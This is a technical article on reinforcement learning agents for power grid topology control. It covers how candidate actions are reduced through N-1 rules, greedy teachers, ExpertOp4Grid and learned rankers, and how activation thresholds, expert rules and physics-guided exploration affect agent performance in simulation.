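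In tests on two small simulated tasks, the modified agent proposed fewer forbidden actions and succeeded more often than standard deep Q-learning. One task was a maze with 15 actions, only three of which worked in any given room. Standard deep Q-learning reached the exit in about 20% of episodes. It often failed because it had learned which actions worked in one room but kept repeating forbidden ones in the others. The other task was a text adventure with 46 commands, which standard deep Q-learning solved about half the time. The modified agent still had to propose forbidden actions to learn about them, so the method's safety depends on the mechanism that rejects them.

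## How are thousands of candidate actions cut to the few that matter?

An agent with a reduced action set can perform only as well as the actions in that set allow. On the 36-substation test grid, engineers start with 66,810 bus-splitting actions and usually keep a few hundred. They can rule out some by looking at how each substation is wired. To judge the rest, they have to simulate them on many grid states or rely on people who know the grid well.

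Most designs don't let the agent switch lines. If an agent could switch a line and split a substation in the same step, each combination would be a separate option, giving about 3.9 million on this grid. Among the agents that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed, only one combined line switching with substation splitting, and it used just 251 actions on the 14-substation grid. Most later designs reconnect lines by a fixed rule once the cooldown ends, so the agent only chooses which substation to split and how.

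### Rules that only look at the wiring

Consider a substation with one generator, one consumer and four lines. With n = 6 elements, of which m = 2 are not lines, the formula for usable arrangements gives

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1) = 32 − 3 = 29

This already leaves out duplicates and arrangements that cut off the generator or the consumer. Grid2Op now leaves out duplicates by default, but teams in the first competition had to remove them themselves. One team cut its list of bus-splitting actions from 312 to 156 this way.

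The N-0 rule also requires every busbar in use to have at least two elements. This excludes arrangements in which a line is alone on a busbar. Such a line leads nowhere, so the split is a roundabout way of disconnecting it. If ℓ is the number of lines, the rule leaves

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1) − ℓ = 29 − 4 = 25

According to the experts whom the survey cites, the remaining actions are more stable.

The N-1 rule is stricter and requires at least two lines on every busbar in use. If one of them fails, the generators and consumers on that busbar still have the other. de Mol, Barbieri and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, call this structural N-1 security and derive the number of arrangements that satisfy it:

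2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1) − 2ᵐℓ = 29 − 16 = 13

There are four ways to choose the line that is alone. For each, the generator and the consumer can each be on that line's busbar or the other one, which gives 16 arrangements to remove. Of the 13 that remain, one leaves the substation unsplit. The other 12 divide the lines into two pairs, which is possible in three ways, each with four ways to place the generator and the consumer.

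(Both formulas need a correction for small substations. If there is only one line, neither rule removes anything further. If there are two, the N-1 formula subtracts 2ᵐ instead of 2 × 2ᵐ, because isolating one line also isolates the other. The N-0 formula needs the same correction when the substation has two lines and nothing else.)

Under the N-1 rule, an agent cannot split a substation with fewer than four lines. Applying this rule to the small 14-substation grid, De Mol and colleagues cut the number of actions from 178 to 73. The number of possible arrangements of the whole grid, which is the product of the numbers of arrangements at each substation, fell from about 390 billion to 330,000.

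The rule ensures that a busbar has a second line, but this does not guarantee the full N-1 criterion. The second line may not be able to carry the extra power if the first one fails. If one of the two lines is already out for maintenance, losing the other still cuts off everything on that busbar.

### Why these rules barely shrink a larger grid

On the 36-substation grid, the N-1 rule leaves 65,985 of the 66,810 actions, removing just over 1%. It removes so few because nearly all the actions come from one large substation, number 16. Malte Lehna and colleagues put its share at more than 97.9% in *Managing power grids through topology actions*. The formula gives about the same share for a substation with 17 elements, which would have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, actions.

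If 12 of the 17 elements are lines, there are 65,505 usable arrangements, and the N-1 rule removes 2⁵ × 12 = 384 of them, or 0.6%, compared with 55% at the substation with four lines. Each extra line adds only one more way to leave a single line alone on a busbar, but it doubles the number of ways to divide the lines between the busbars. With 12 lines, nearly every division therefore puts at least two on each busbar.

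The N-0 rule removes even fewer arrangements. It removes at most one for each end of a line, so at most 118 across the grid's 59 lines.

Another rule keeps only substations above a minimum size. SMAAC, an agent from a 2020 competition, ignored substations with five elements or fewer, which left 66,674 actions, or 99.8% of the total. The survey calls this mask reduction, although it is a fixed cut unrelated to action masking. SMAAC handled the large number of actions mainly by having its neural network propose a busbar for each element instead of scoring every arrangement. A substation with 17 elements therefore needs about 16 outputs instead of 65,505.

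Most other designers cut far more actions. According to the survey, they typically kept 208 to 1,080 bus-splitting actions (0.3% to 1.6%) on the 36-substation grid and 314 to 2,030 (0.4% to 2.8%) on the 118-substation grid. The percentages make the cuts look more extreme than they are, because ignoring substation 16 alone would leave only about 2% of the actions on the 36-substation grid.

The survey describes a trade-off between keeping every action an emergency might require and keeping the list short enough for the agent to learn from. With 208 actions, an agent that tries one per step gets through the list in about 17 hours of simulated operation instead of 232 days, so it can try each action in many states.

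There is also some evidence that a grid needs few actions. The researchers who introduced the N-0 rule used it to train an agent with 112 actions on a version of the 14-substation grid. The agent completed 96.5% of the simulated weeks while changing only three substations.

### A greedy program as teacher

The most common way to find the useful actions is to let a greedy agent search for them before training. The best-known example comes from Binbinchen, a team in the 2020 NeurIPS competition whose code Lehna and colleagues later analysed.

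Binbinchen called the search program the teacher. It runs the simulated grid without intervening until the highest line loading exceeds 92.5%. It then simulates every topology action one step ahead and takes the one that leads to the lowest maximum line loading. It records this action and continues. After many simulated scenarios, the researchers sort the recorded actions by how often the teacher chose them and keep the most frequent ones, setting the cutoff by hand.

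This search takes at least three minutes per overload, which would be far too slow for a control room, and a thousand overloads would take at least two days. But it only has to run once, before training.

The ordinary teacher supplied 146 of the 208 actions on the list. A second version of the teacher, which disconnected important lines to imitate the competition's opponent, supplied the other 62.

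A greedy agent called the tutor then chose actions from the short list. It did nothing while all lines were below 90% of their limits. When any line exceeded that level, it simulated the 62 actions chosen for disconnected lines, and tried the other 146 only if none of the 62 was good enough. A neural network called the junior was trained to imitate the tutor's decisions. The final agent, the senior, started with the junior's weights and continued to learn with PPO.

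Because the teacher looks only one step ahead, it can miss actions that are useful in combination. For example, one split may do little by itself but make a second split at another substation very effective. The teacher rarely selects the first split, so the final agent may never be able to learn the sequence. Van der Sar and colleagues raise this as the main objection to greedy reduction. Ranking by frequency has a similar weakness, since an action that is essential in rare conditions is selected too seldom to rank highly.

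### Choosing actions that survive the loss of a line

The greedy teacher picks actions without checking what would happen if another line failed. Suppose one action lowers the highest line loading to 0.85, but losing a certain line would then push another line to 1.20. A second action lowers the highest loading only to 0.92, but no single failure would push any line above 0.98. The greedy teacher picks the first action, although the second is safer.

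Lehna and colleagues therefore built an N-1 teacher. For each topology action a, the program disconnects each line l from a chosen subset in turn and simulates the resulting loading ρⱼ of every line j. It then takes the action whose worst case is the least bad:

minimise over a: max over l and j of ρⱼ(a, l)

With a subset of ten lines, this search takes about 670,000 simulations per decision, so Lehna and colleagues recommend using expert knowledge to choose the lines. The search calculates whether the remaining lines can carry the power, while the structural N-1 rule checks only whether a second line exists. The result holds only for the lines in the subset and the grid states that came up during the search.

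The N-1 teacher contributed 300 actions, which raised the total from 208 to 508. The survey reports that the score rose from 46.89 for Binbinchen's agent to 49.12 for the new one, but this difference is a poor measure of what the N-1 actions contributed. The 46.89 is the original agent's competition result, while the 49.12 is an average over 30 random seeds. The new agent was also improved by a rule that returns the substations to their original unsplit state when the highest line loading is below 80% and a simulation favours the change.

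Lehna and colleagues also tested the changes one at a time, on the 24 test weeks of the 2020 competition with the same 30 seeds:

| Agent | Actions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor with the original list | 208 | 38.44 |
| Tutor that tries the N-1 actions first | 508 | 41.88 |
| The same tutor with return to the original state | 508 | 48.90 |
| PPO agent with return to the original state | 508 | 49.12 |

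Adding the N-1 actions and trying them first raised the score by 3.4 points, and returning to the original state raised it by a further 7.0. Both gains were statistically significant. The scores in the last two rows did not differ significantly, so training with PPO did not measurably improve the score, although it made decisions faster. Lehna and colleagues conclude that success seems to depend heavily on having the right set of actions. They could not compare the new PPO agent with Binbinchen's in the same way, because Binbinchen's agent performed poorly in the newer version of the simulator.

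The N-1 actions also changed where the agents intervened. In one run that Lehna and colleagues examined, the original tutor took more than 80% of its actions at five substations. The agents with 508 actions spread theirs more widely and acted more often at substation 16, where they intervened most. Excluding this substation to shorten the list would have removed those actions.

### Stable topologies and hand-picked actions

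An action that relieves a line now may cause trouble a few steps later. For this reason, BDQN, an agent from 2024, uses a list limited to actions that often kept the grid stable in simulation. An action counted as successful if the grid then remained stable for at least four steps, or 20 minutes. After many simulations, 1,080 actions on the 36-substation grid had a success rate above the set threshold and stayed on the list.

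Lehna's group went further with HUGO, an agent for the 118-substation grid presented in 2024. HUGO looks for target topologies, which are arrangements of the whole grid, instead of single actions. A greedy agent first runs many scenarios and records every arrangement in which it brought the line loadings back to a safe level. The researchers save the 500 most frequent. During operation, HUGO picks one of these targets and moves towards it one substation at a time. Because this takes several steps, HUGO starts moving when a line reaches 85% of its limit, whereas its other actions begin at 95%.

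This partly answers the objection that greedy searches miss useful combinations, because an intermediate step no longer has to look good by itself as long as it leads to an arrangement that has worked before. Average survival time rose from 1,160 steps with the group's previous agent to 1,436 with HUGO.

HUGO's list of 2,030 single actions combines automatic search with human judgement. Of these, 2,000 came from a greedy search done for an earlier competition agent, and 30 came from experts at the French operator RTE. The survey reports no test of HUGO without RTE's 30 actions, so their contribution to the result is unknown.

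Other teams also relied on experience, but often without explaining how. One team in 2020 chose 200 bus-splitting actions by experience and added 100 at random. Another agent, built for the 14-substation grid, could use only nine actions. Its designers selected them because they led to "desirable power network topologies", but did not document what made a topology desirable. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the experience behind such lists may itself come from greedy simulations. If so, calling a list "expert" may mean only that experts made the final selection.

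The survey's figures for some of the agents on the larger grids show how much the lists differ in length:

| Agent | Grid | Main method | Bus-splitting actions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binbinchen | 36 substations | Greedy search | 208 | 0.3% |
| Lehna and colleagues' PPO agent | 36 substations | Greedy and N-1 search | 508 | 0.8% |
| BDQN | 36 substations | Stability over four steps | 1,080 | 1.6% |
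| HUGO | 118 substations | Greedy search and 30 RTE actions | 2,030 | 2.8% |

The shares in the first two rows are approximate. The survey counts actions that specify which busbar each element should be on, which is the kind most agents use. But Binbinchen's list includes actions that move certain elements to the other busbar, so the same action can produce different arrangements depending on where the elements are now.

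### How ExpertOp4Grid finds a remedy

A greedy search uses no knowledge of the grid, so it must simulate every candidate action. ExpertOp4Grid, an open-source expert system from RTE that requires no training, instead analyses where the power flows and simulates only the actions that look promising.

The user or a controlling program gives ExpertOp4Grid the current state of the grid and one overloaded line. ExpertOp4Grid simulates the grid with this line disconnected and compares the flows before and after. The differences form a graph that shows which lines would carry less power and which would carry more.

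The program then searches this graph for patterns experts have described. One is the constrained path, the chain of lines that feeds power through the overload. Another is a loop path, a parallel route that could take some of that power. The most promising substations lie on the constrained path or at hubs where several paths meet. Splitting one of them can push power off the constrained path and onto a loop path.

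ExpertOp4Grid ranks these substations and, within each of them, the possible arrangements. *ExpertOp4Grid Recommender*, a later tool built on the same principles, publishes a formula for this score. It considers one busbar of the split substation and separates the flows in the graph into those that would relieve the overload and those that would make it worse. For a substation upstream of the overload, *ExpertOp4Grid Recommender* calculates

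score = (R − O)/T × (R − W)

where R is the relieving flow out of the busbar, W is the worsening flow out of it, T is the total of all flows in and out, and O is all of that total except R. Suppose R is 60 MW, W is 10 MW and a further 10 MW flows in. Then O is 20 and T is 80, so the score is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the arrangement instead puts 40 MW of relieving and 30 MW of worsening flow on the busbar, O is 40 and the score is zero. The formula therefore favours splits that keep the two kinds of flow apart.

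This ranking uses the graph alone and costs very little. Only then does ExpertOp4Grid simulate the best candidates. RTE France grades the results on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|
| 4 | All overloads disappear |
| 3 | Only the overload in question disappears |
| 2 | The overload in question becomes smaller |
| 1 | The overload disappears, but others get worse |
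| 0 | The action fails |

An action that partly solves the problem ranks above one that solves it fully but causes trouble elsewhere. This makes sense on a grid, where one overload can set off a cascade.

In the documentation's example, which uses the 2019 competition grid, the line between substations 4 and 5 is overloaded. The best action moves two lines to another busbar at substation 4, which divides the flow, and gets a grade of 4. Another candidate also relieves the line but overloads a different one, so it gets a grade of 1. A third does not relieve the line and gets 0. The user receives the full ranking, with the flow on the line before and after each action and a list of the lines that would get worse.

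The later recommender applies similar reasoning to line switching. Disconnecting a line on the constrained path shifts some power elsewhere, and the tool calculates a useful range for this shift. The range runs from the minimum needed to bring the worst line back to its limit to the maximum the other lines can absorb before one is overloaded. If the range is 30 to 80 MW, the score is highest at 70 MW. It is negative below 30 MW, where the action is useless, and above 80 MW, where it is dangerous. A count of how often each action was chosen does not distinguish useless actions from dangerous ones.

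ExpertOp4Grid handles one overloaded line at a time and considers only the current time step, so it cannot prepare for the evening peak. RTE built an agent around it, *ExpertAgent*, which runs it whenever an overload occurs. In Lehna and colleagues' comparison, an expert agent of this type had an average score of 26.45, compared with zero for the do-nothing agent and 38.44 for the greedy tutor with 208 actions. Several lines may be overloaded at once on a grid where an opponent disconnects lines, which may explain part of the gap between the expert agent and the tutor.

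### ExpertAgent: suggestions in place of a full search

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI in critical infrastructure, has developed a different agent that is also called ExpertAgent. It too uses ExpertOp4Grid, but to draw up a reduced action set. The project's code is on GitHub, and ainetus' *T2.1_deep_expert* is a public copy.

ExpertAgent follows Lehna and colleagues' approach with one major change. Their teacher simulates every action on the grid whenever a line is overloaded, while ExpertAgent replaces this search with suggestions from ExpertOp4Grid. The package contains one script that collects suggestions and another that, judging by its name, collects them while an opponent attacks the grid. Engineers run these scripts before operation, and the agent then works with the resulting list.

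There are two versions. The heuristic version needs no training. When the grid is in trouble, it runs a greedy search over the reduced action set and combines this with fixed rules. Its developers adapted most of this code from the agent that won the 2023 competition. In the other version, an agent learns with PPO which of the listed actions to take, and some of the fixed rules remain in place around it. Both versions were built for a small test grid from the project, and the suggested evaluation runs 15 episodes of up to a week. (The same package includes DeepQExpert, which uses expert knowledge to direct exploration towards certain zones of the grid.)

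ExpertOp4Grid should avoid the most simulations in the preparation phase. A full search simulates tens of thousands of splits at substation 16 for every overload, even when the overload is at the other end of the grid. ExpertOp4Grid would rank that substation low in such cases and simulate actions elsewhere. But it may find only remedies that fit the patterns its designers described, whereas a full search can find an effective split that no expert would have expected.

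It is not yet clear which effect matters more. The repository shows its results only as charts of reward and survival time, and no public project report appears to give scores for either version. The older expert agent's low score is not enough to tell, because that agent had to rely on the suggestions for a single moment, whereas ExpertAgent collects suggestions from many situations and then searches or learns among them.

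### Learning which actions to consider

Most actions on a fixed list are irrelevant to any given overload. A neural network can rank the listed actions for the current state, so that the program simulates only the most promising ones.

Binbinchen's design already works this way. In Lehna and colleagues' tests, the junior's first choice matched the tutor's in only 37% of cases, but the tutor's choice was among the junior's top 20 in 92%, so simulating 20 actions instead of 208 would usually find it. The final PPO agent goes down its own ranking, simulating actions one at a time until it finds a suitable one. The advantage over removing low-ranked actions from the list is that they remain available if everything above them fails.

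De Mol and colleagues divide the task by location. In one version of their system, a greedy agent at each substation proposes the best local action, and a coordinator trained with PPO chooses among the proposals, so it considers at most one action per substation. On the 14-substation grid, this version outperformed a single PPO agent both with and without an opponent. However, the greedy agents still have to simulate every local arrangement, which at a substation like number 16 would be most of the original work.

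Graph neural networks are a natural choice for ranking actions because they represent the grid as nodes and connections and pass information along the connections, so their calculations adapt when a split changes the grid's layout. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) trains such a network to imitate a greedy agent that acts when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. Earlier imitators were trained only on the action the greedy agent took, so if the best action would lower the highest loading to 91% and the second best to 92%, the second counted as wrong. The new network is trained on the simulated results of all the candidates, so it can learn that the two are nearly as good. According to van der Sar and colleagues, it did better than the leading reinforcement learning agents on the 118-substation grid. It ranked only HUGO's 2,030 actions, so it still relied on a fixed reduction.

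A trained model can also predict the effects of an action without running the simulator. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) presents a graph-based model that predicts line loadings up to five steps ahead for different actions in the same state. The model ranked the better action first in 72% of pairs, and in 81% when both were redispatch actions. It identified the best action 68% of the time, but only 3% of the time when the researchers hid the action from it, which confirms that it had learned something about the actions and not just about how stressed the grid was.

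These accuracies are high enough for choosing which actions to simulate first, but not for removing actions permanently. The model puts more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, so a short list based on it alone would sometimes leave out the action that is needed.

Language models can make a similar first selection, described in words. In an example from *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), three lines along one corridor are at 112%, 138% and 143% of their limits. The model attributes the problem to a lack of parallel routes and identifies substations 22 and 58, at the edge of the corridor, as places where a different busbar arrangement could help. This resembles ExpertOp4Grid's ranking of substations, except that the language model interprets the grid data instead of calculating where the power would go. Identifying two substations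 narrows the search considerably, but someone still has to simulate the arrangements there to see whether any relieves the lines.

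## How can expert-defined zones constrain an agent while it trains?

Besides reducing the set of actions an agent can take, experts can limit when and where it acts. They can define a zone of states, such as every state in which some line is above 95% of its limit, and keep the agent inactive outside it. They can also mark out part of the network, such as the substations around an overloaded line, and direct the agent to try actions there.

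Many grid agents use zones of states, and one experiment has tested in detail how wide these zones should be. Fewer agents use zones of the network, and there is much less evidence for them.

### The activation threshold

Most zones of states have a single boundary, the activation threshold. At every step, the program finds the highest line loading on the grid, ρmax. If ρmax is above the threshold, the agent chooses an action. Otherwise, the program does nothing or follows a simple rule. Some programs first simulate doing nothing for one step and compare the predicted loading with the threshold.

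Van der Sar and colleagues found thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0 in the agents they surveyed, averaging 0.93. Designers tend to set them higher on larger grids. The average is 0.90 for grids with 14 substations and 0.96 for grids with 118.

With a threshold, the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error that a quiet grid needs no intervention. But it cannot prepare for the evening peak while the grid is quiet, even though planning ahead was one of the reasons for using reinforcement learning. It also makes few decisions per simulated day, so it gets less practice. Some designers therefore use a lower threshold in training than in operation.

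A single threshold can also end an intervention too early. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (Dwivedi, Paternain and Tajer, 2024) uses one threshold for starting and a lower one for stopping. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.85, and an action reduces the loading of the most heavily loaded line from 0.97 to 0.94. The agent keeps acting until the loading reaches 0.85. With a single threshold of 0.95, it would stop at once and might have to start again five minutes later.

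### Decisions at irregular intervals

An activation threshold turns the standard Markov decision process, in which the agent decides at every step, into a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. The next decision may come after one step or after a thousand, depending partly on how well the agent acted, and the learning algorithm has to account for these gaps.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, write out the adjustment. If k steps pass between one decision and the next, the program credits the first decision with the discounted rewards of all k steps:

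R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

It then discounts everything after the next decision by γᵏ instead of γ.

Suppose the grid earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. One action keeps the grid calm for a single step and another keeps it calm for 100. The program credits the first action with 1 and the second with 63.4. If it recorded only the reward from the step when the agent acted, both would get 1, and the agent would have little reason to prefer the action that solved the problem. Van der Sar and colleagues had to modify a standard implementation of PPO for this reason.

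### Why acting less helped

Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO agents at four thresholds on the simulated 14-substation grid, each for 100,000 decisions, and then tested every agent at all four. The table shows the percentage of test episodes without an opponent that the agents completed, averaged over five training runs.

| | Trained at 0.8 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
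|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 0.8 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Run at 0.9 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 32.0 |
| Run at 0.95 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| Run at 0.99 | 60.6 | 75.6 | 91.6 | 92.6 |

Agents that used the same threshold during and after training completed 13.0% of the episodes at 0.8, 78.6% at 0.95 and 92.6% at 0.99. Part of this gain does not come from learning, because raising the threshold to 0.99 after training took the agents trained at 0.8 from 13.0% to 60.6% without changing their neural networks. At the lower threshold, these agents had been harming the grid by intervening when it was safe.

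Other measurements support this explanation. With a threshold of 0.8 throughout, the agents used 77 different substation arrangements on average, and 18 of the grid's 20 lines were overloaded at some point. With a threshold of 0.99, they used 14 arrangements and overloaded seven lines. Every split redirects power, so an unnecessary one can cause another problem. The agents with higher thresholds also took fewer actions that changed nothing.

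Training at 0.99 takes longer because the agent has to wait for the grid to come close to its limits. To check whether the extra time explained the result, van der Sar and colleagues also trained all the agents for the same length of time. The agents trained at 0.8 still performed worse than those trained at 0.99.

Acting earlier did not help agents in the experiment when an opponent was disconnecting lines. A threshold of 0.99 was again the best for agents that had trained against the opponent, although none of them completed an episode. They survived 7.0% of the time steps with a threshold of 0.99, 5.7% with 0.95 and 1.7% with 0.8. Doing nothing achieved 1.9%, slightly more than the agents with the 0.8 threshold.

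Van der Sar and colleagues expect performance to fall above 1.0, where the agent might act too late to save a line. The best value probably also depends on what the agent does. These agents could relieve a line with a single split, whereas HUGO moves towards a target arrangement over several steps, starting at 0.85.

### Rules that act in the agent's place

Designers often add rules to handle tasks they don't want the agent to learn. The most common rule reconnects a line once its cooldown ends, on the assumption that a grid is more robust with more lines in service. In van der Sar and colleagues' version, the program first simulates the reconnection and carries it out only if the result is better than that of the planned action.

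This rule hardly matters without an opponent, since trained agents keep the lines from disconnecting and use it less than once in 200 episodes. With an opponent, they use it three or four times per episode. Agents that trained and ran with the rule survived 5.7% of the time steps, compared with 3.8% for agents that never had it.

However, the assumption behind the rule does not always hold. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* includes an agent that only reconnects lines, choosing the one with the best estimated immediate reward. On the simulated 118-substation grid, it survived 2,814 steps on average, while an agent that did nothing survived 4,372. A reconnected line draws power, which can later overload the lines that feed it.

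Another rule disconnects a line that has been overloaded for several steps, before the automatic protection does. Van der Sar and colleagues found that this rule had no significant effect, because the trained agents used it only about once in 100 episodes, even with an opponent.

A third common rule, which Lehna and colleagues also used, applies when the grid is safe. It returns split substations to their reference topology, in which all elements share one busbar. Designers usually apply it when ρmax is below a threshold set between 0.8 and 0.95. To stop the grid from switching back and forth, one team set a minimum time between returns, and another allowed them only between three and six in the morning.

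On the 14-substation grid without an opponent, van der Sar and colleagues' agents completed 78.6% of episodes when trained and operated without this rule, and 88.8% with the best return thresholds, 0.9 in training and 0.95 in operation. Adding the rule only after training brought no improvement, so the agents seem to have benefited from learning to work with it.

### The 2022 challenge baseline

Rules can also limit the size of an action. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) describes an example agent that the organisers of the 2022 competition gave to participants. The agent controls 42 renewable generators and seven batteries on the 118-substation grid, but does not split substations. Its neural network outputs 49 numbers, which set how far to curtail each generator (reduce its production below what the weather allows)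 and how much to charge or discharge each battery.

At each step, the program reconnects every line it can. If the highest line loading would then stay below 0.99 without further action, the program does nothing else. Otherwise, it uses the neural network's proposed action, reducing the action if it is too large.

Serré and colleagues added the cap because their agents tended to change many generators at once, violating a simulator constraint and ending the episode. When an agent curtails wind power, other power stations have to replace it, and they can change their output only at a limited rate.

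To tune the rules, Serré and colleagues first set the parameter for the cap to 60 and found that 0.99 was the best activation threshold. They then kept the threshold at 0.99, varied the cap parameter and found that 60 was best. Since they varied one parameter at a time from a hand-picked starting point, another combination might do better. Still, 0.99 was also the best threshold in van der Sar and colleagues' experiment, which used a different grid and a different kind of action.

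The best agent scored 26.80 on the test scenarios, on a scale where doing nothing scores zero. It also outperformed the expert rules alone, so the neural network contributed to the score. Serré and colleagues trained it with an activation threshold of only 0.2, which let it practise in almost every state, then raised the threshold to 0.99. In van der Sar and colleagues' experiment, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 after training worked less well than training at 0.99. The 2022 baseline might therefore have scored higher if trained with a threshold closer to 0.99, although the effect may differ for continuous actions.

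### DeepQExpert and zones of the network

DeepQExpert comes from the same AI4REALNET package as ExpertAgent. The copy of the documentation hosted by ainetus describes it as an extended deep Q-learning agent that focuses its exploration on "specific zones of a power grid".

The simplest way to focus exploration is to draw the agent's random actions from the zone instead of the whole grid. Suppose a zone on the 14-substation grid contains 40 of the 178 bus-splitting actions. When the agent picks at random, it then chooses each of those 40 actions 4.45 times as often as before.

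In this simple version, the agent can still act outside the zone whenever an action there has the highest estimated value. If the network overestimates such an action, the agent will eventually take it, see the poor result and correct the estimate. The agent can also discover useful actions outside the zone, which an agent confined to the zone would never do.

The documentation does not define a zone. Engineers might fix the zones in advance, or the program might derive them from the current overload. In the second case, ExpertOp4Grid, which the same package uses to suggest actions, could identify the relevant substations. The two designs would behave differently because a fixed zone can exclude the substation most relevant to the current overload.

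It is also unclear how well DeepQExpert works. The suggested training run lasts a million steps on the 14-substation grid, and the evaluation program plots reward and survival time, but the documentation gives no numerical scores. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the period to September 2025, mentions methods for reducing the action space but gives no results for DeepQExpert. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, lists DeepQExpert among the agents on the project's software platform, with further releases planned until March 2027.

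Some indirect evidence suggests that zones of the network could work. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests without an opponent, a greedy agent completed every episode on the 14-substation grid while changing only five substations. Actions on those five were therefore enough, at least under those conditions.

Zone boundaries are hard to draw because a split can change the flow on a line at the other end of the grid, so the substation nearest to an overload may not be the best place to act. The survey describes one attempt to divide a grid by how strongly the loss of one line affects the flow on another, instead of by distance. Agents responsible for the resulting areas performed well compared with a single central agent, but all of these agents used mathematical optimisation, not reinforcement learning.

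### Exploration guided by power-flow calculations

Physics-guided exploration uses the same kind of calculation to find promising actions for the current state, so nobody has to define a fixed zone. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* applies it to line switching, which most other designs leave out. On the 36-substation grid, the agent can disconnect or reconnect any of the 59 lines or do nothing, which gives it 119 actions.

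Disconnecting a line can relieve another line that carries the same power further along its route. Quantities called line outage distribution factors predict the effect. If line k carries a flow Fₖ, its removal changes the flow on line ℓ to approximately

new Fℓ = Fℓ + LODFℓₖ × Fₖ

A factor of 0.3 means that 30% of the power on line k moves to line ℓ. If both flows are positive, a negative factor means that removing line k reduces the flow on line ℓ. The formula is a linear approximation, so it is much faster than a full simulation but less accurate.

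During training, the agent explores with a probability that starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.05. In an exploratory step, the program works as follows:

1. It lists the lines that the agent may currently disconnect and finds the most heavily loaded line on the grid.
2. For each possible removal, it estimates the new flow on that line and keeps the removal if the flow would be within the limit.
3. It estimates the flows on all the other lines and discards any removal that would leave one of them above its limit.
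4. It adds every line that the agent may reconnect.
5. It estimates the immediate reward of each remaining action and takes the best.

Suppose line A carries 105 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. Line B carries 40 MW, and the factor for its effect on line A is −0.25. Removing line B would reduce line A's flow to 95 MW, so this removal passes the second step. Line C carries 80 MW and has a limit of 90 MW. If the factor for line C is 0.2, line C's flow rises to 88 MW and the removal stays on the list. If the factor is 0.3, the flow rises to 92 MW and the program discards the removal.

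The filter becomes very strict when two lines are overloaded at once, because the third step discards any removal that fixes one overload but not the other. It also evaluates actions only one step ahead, like a greedy agent.

In the remaining steps, the agent relies on what it has learned. It shortlists the five permitted actions with the highest estimated values and chooses the one with the best estimated immediate reward.

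*RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* compares this design with agents that explored by choosing random permitted actions. Both kinds acted only in critical states, with a threshold of 0.95 on the 36-substation grid and 1.0 on the larger one. They trained for 20 hours on the smaller grid and 15 hours on the larger. The table shows how many steps they survived on average in simulated episodes of 8,062 steps. The switching cost is the weight of the reward's penalty for using line switches.

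| Grid | Switching cost | Random exploration | Physics-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations | 0 | 5,929 | 6,657 |
| 36 substations | 1 | 5,327 | 6,604 |
| 36 substations | 1.5 | 4,916 | 6,761 |
| 118 substations | 0 | 4,813 | 5,767 |

On the 36-substation grid, the advantage of guided over random exploration grew from 12% without a switching cost to 38% with the highest one. At the highest cost, the agents that explored randomly did nothing in 93% of critical states, compared with 47% for the guided agents. Random exploration rarely finds a removal whose benefit outweighs the switching cost, so the agents that relied on it mostly learned not to switch. They survived only slightly longer than an agent that never acted, which lasted 4,734 steps.

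This result is compatible with the finding that agents do better when they act less. In the threshold experiment, agents did harm by acting on a safe grid, whereas these agents acted only in critical states, where a well-chosen action can prevent a blackout.

The guided agents made more decisions in the same training time, so some of their advantage may come from having more experience. The extra experience is still a benefit for an engineer with a fixed computing budget, but it makes it harder to tell how much the agent learned from each guided decision.

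Dwivedi and colleagues extend the method to generator output. Each generator can reduce its output by a fixed amount, leave it unchanged or increase it by that amount. The amount equals the limit of the slowest generator, since a larger one would exclude generators that cannot change that fast. They use a second set of factors to predict how a change in output affects each line. In their simulations, removing selected lines and adjusting several generators often prevented or delayed blackouts.

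### Reweighting the policy with a prior

Physics-guided exploration affects only the exploratory steps. Dogoulis and Cordy instead apply physical knowledge to every decision the agent makes in a hazardous state, both in training and in operation. They use it to limit the agent to a few candidate actions and to adjust their probabilities.

They start by training a graph neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after each action. Its training data come from simulating actions in hazardous states. They then freeze this network and train the agent with PPO. If L(a) is the predicted loading after action a, the action's score is

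s(a) = −L(a)/τ

where τ controls how strongly the score favours low loadings. Probabilities proportional to exp(s(a)) form what physicists call a Gibbs distribution. Here it serves as a prior, an initial preference among the actions that does not depend on what the agent has learned.

When ρmax reaches the threshold, the program removes the actions that the rules forbid and keeps the K actions with the best scores. This works as an action mask. The agent's own network gives each remaining action a score z(a), and the program calculates

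π(a|s) ∝ exp(z(a) + βs(a))

where β sets the weight of the prior. With β at zero, the prior would still choose the candidates but would not affect the agent's preferences among them.

Suppose three candidate actions have predicted loadings of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.10, and the agent scores them 0, 1 and 1. Without the prior, their probabilities would be 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. Adding the prior, with τ at 0.1 and β at 1, changes them to 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12. The third action, which would probably cause an overload, loses most of its probability. The second action is still more likely than the first despite its higher predicted loading, perhaps because the agent has learned that it leads to better results later.

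Dogoulis and Cordy tested the method in simulation on three grids, using five test weeks of 2,017 steps for each. The table compares it with a PPO agent without the prior.

| Grid | Actions | Candidates (K) | Steps survived by PPO alone | Steps survived with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
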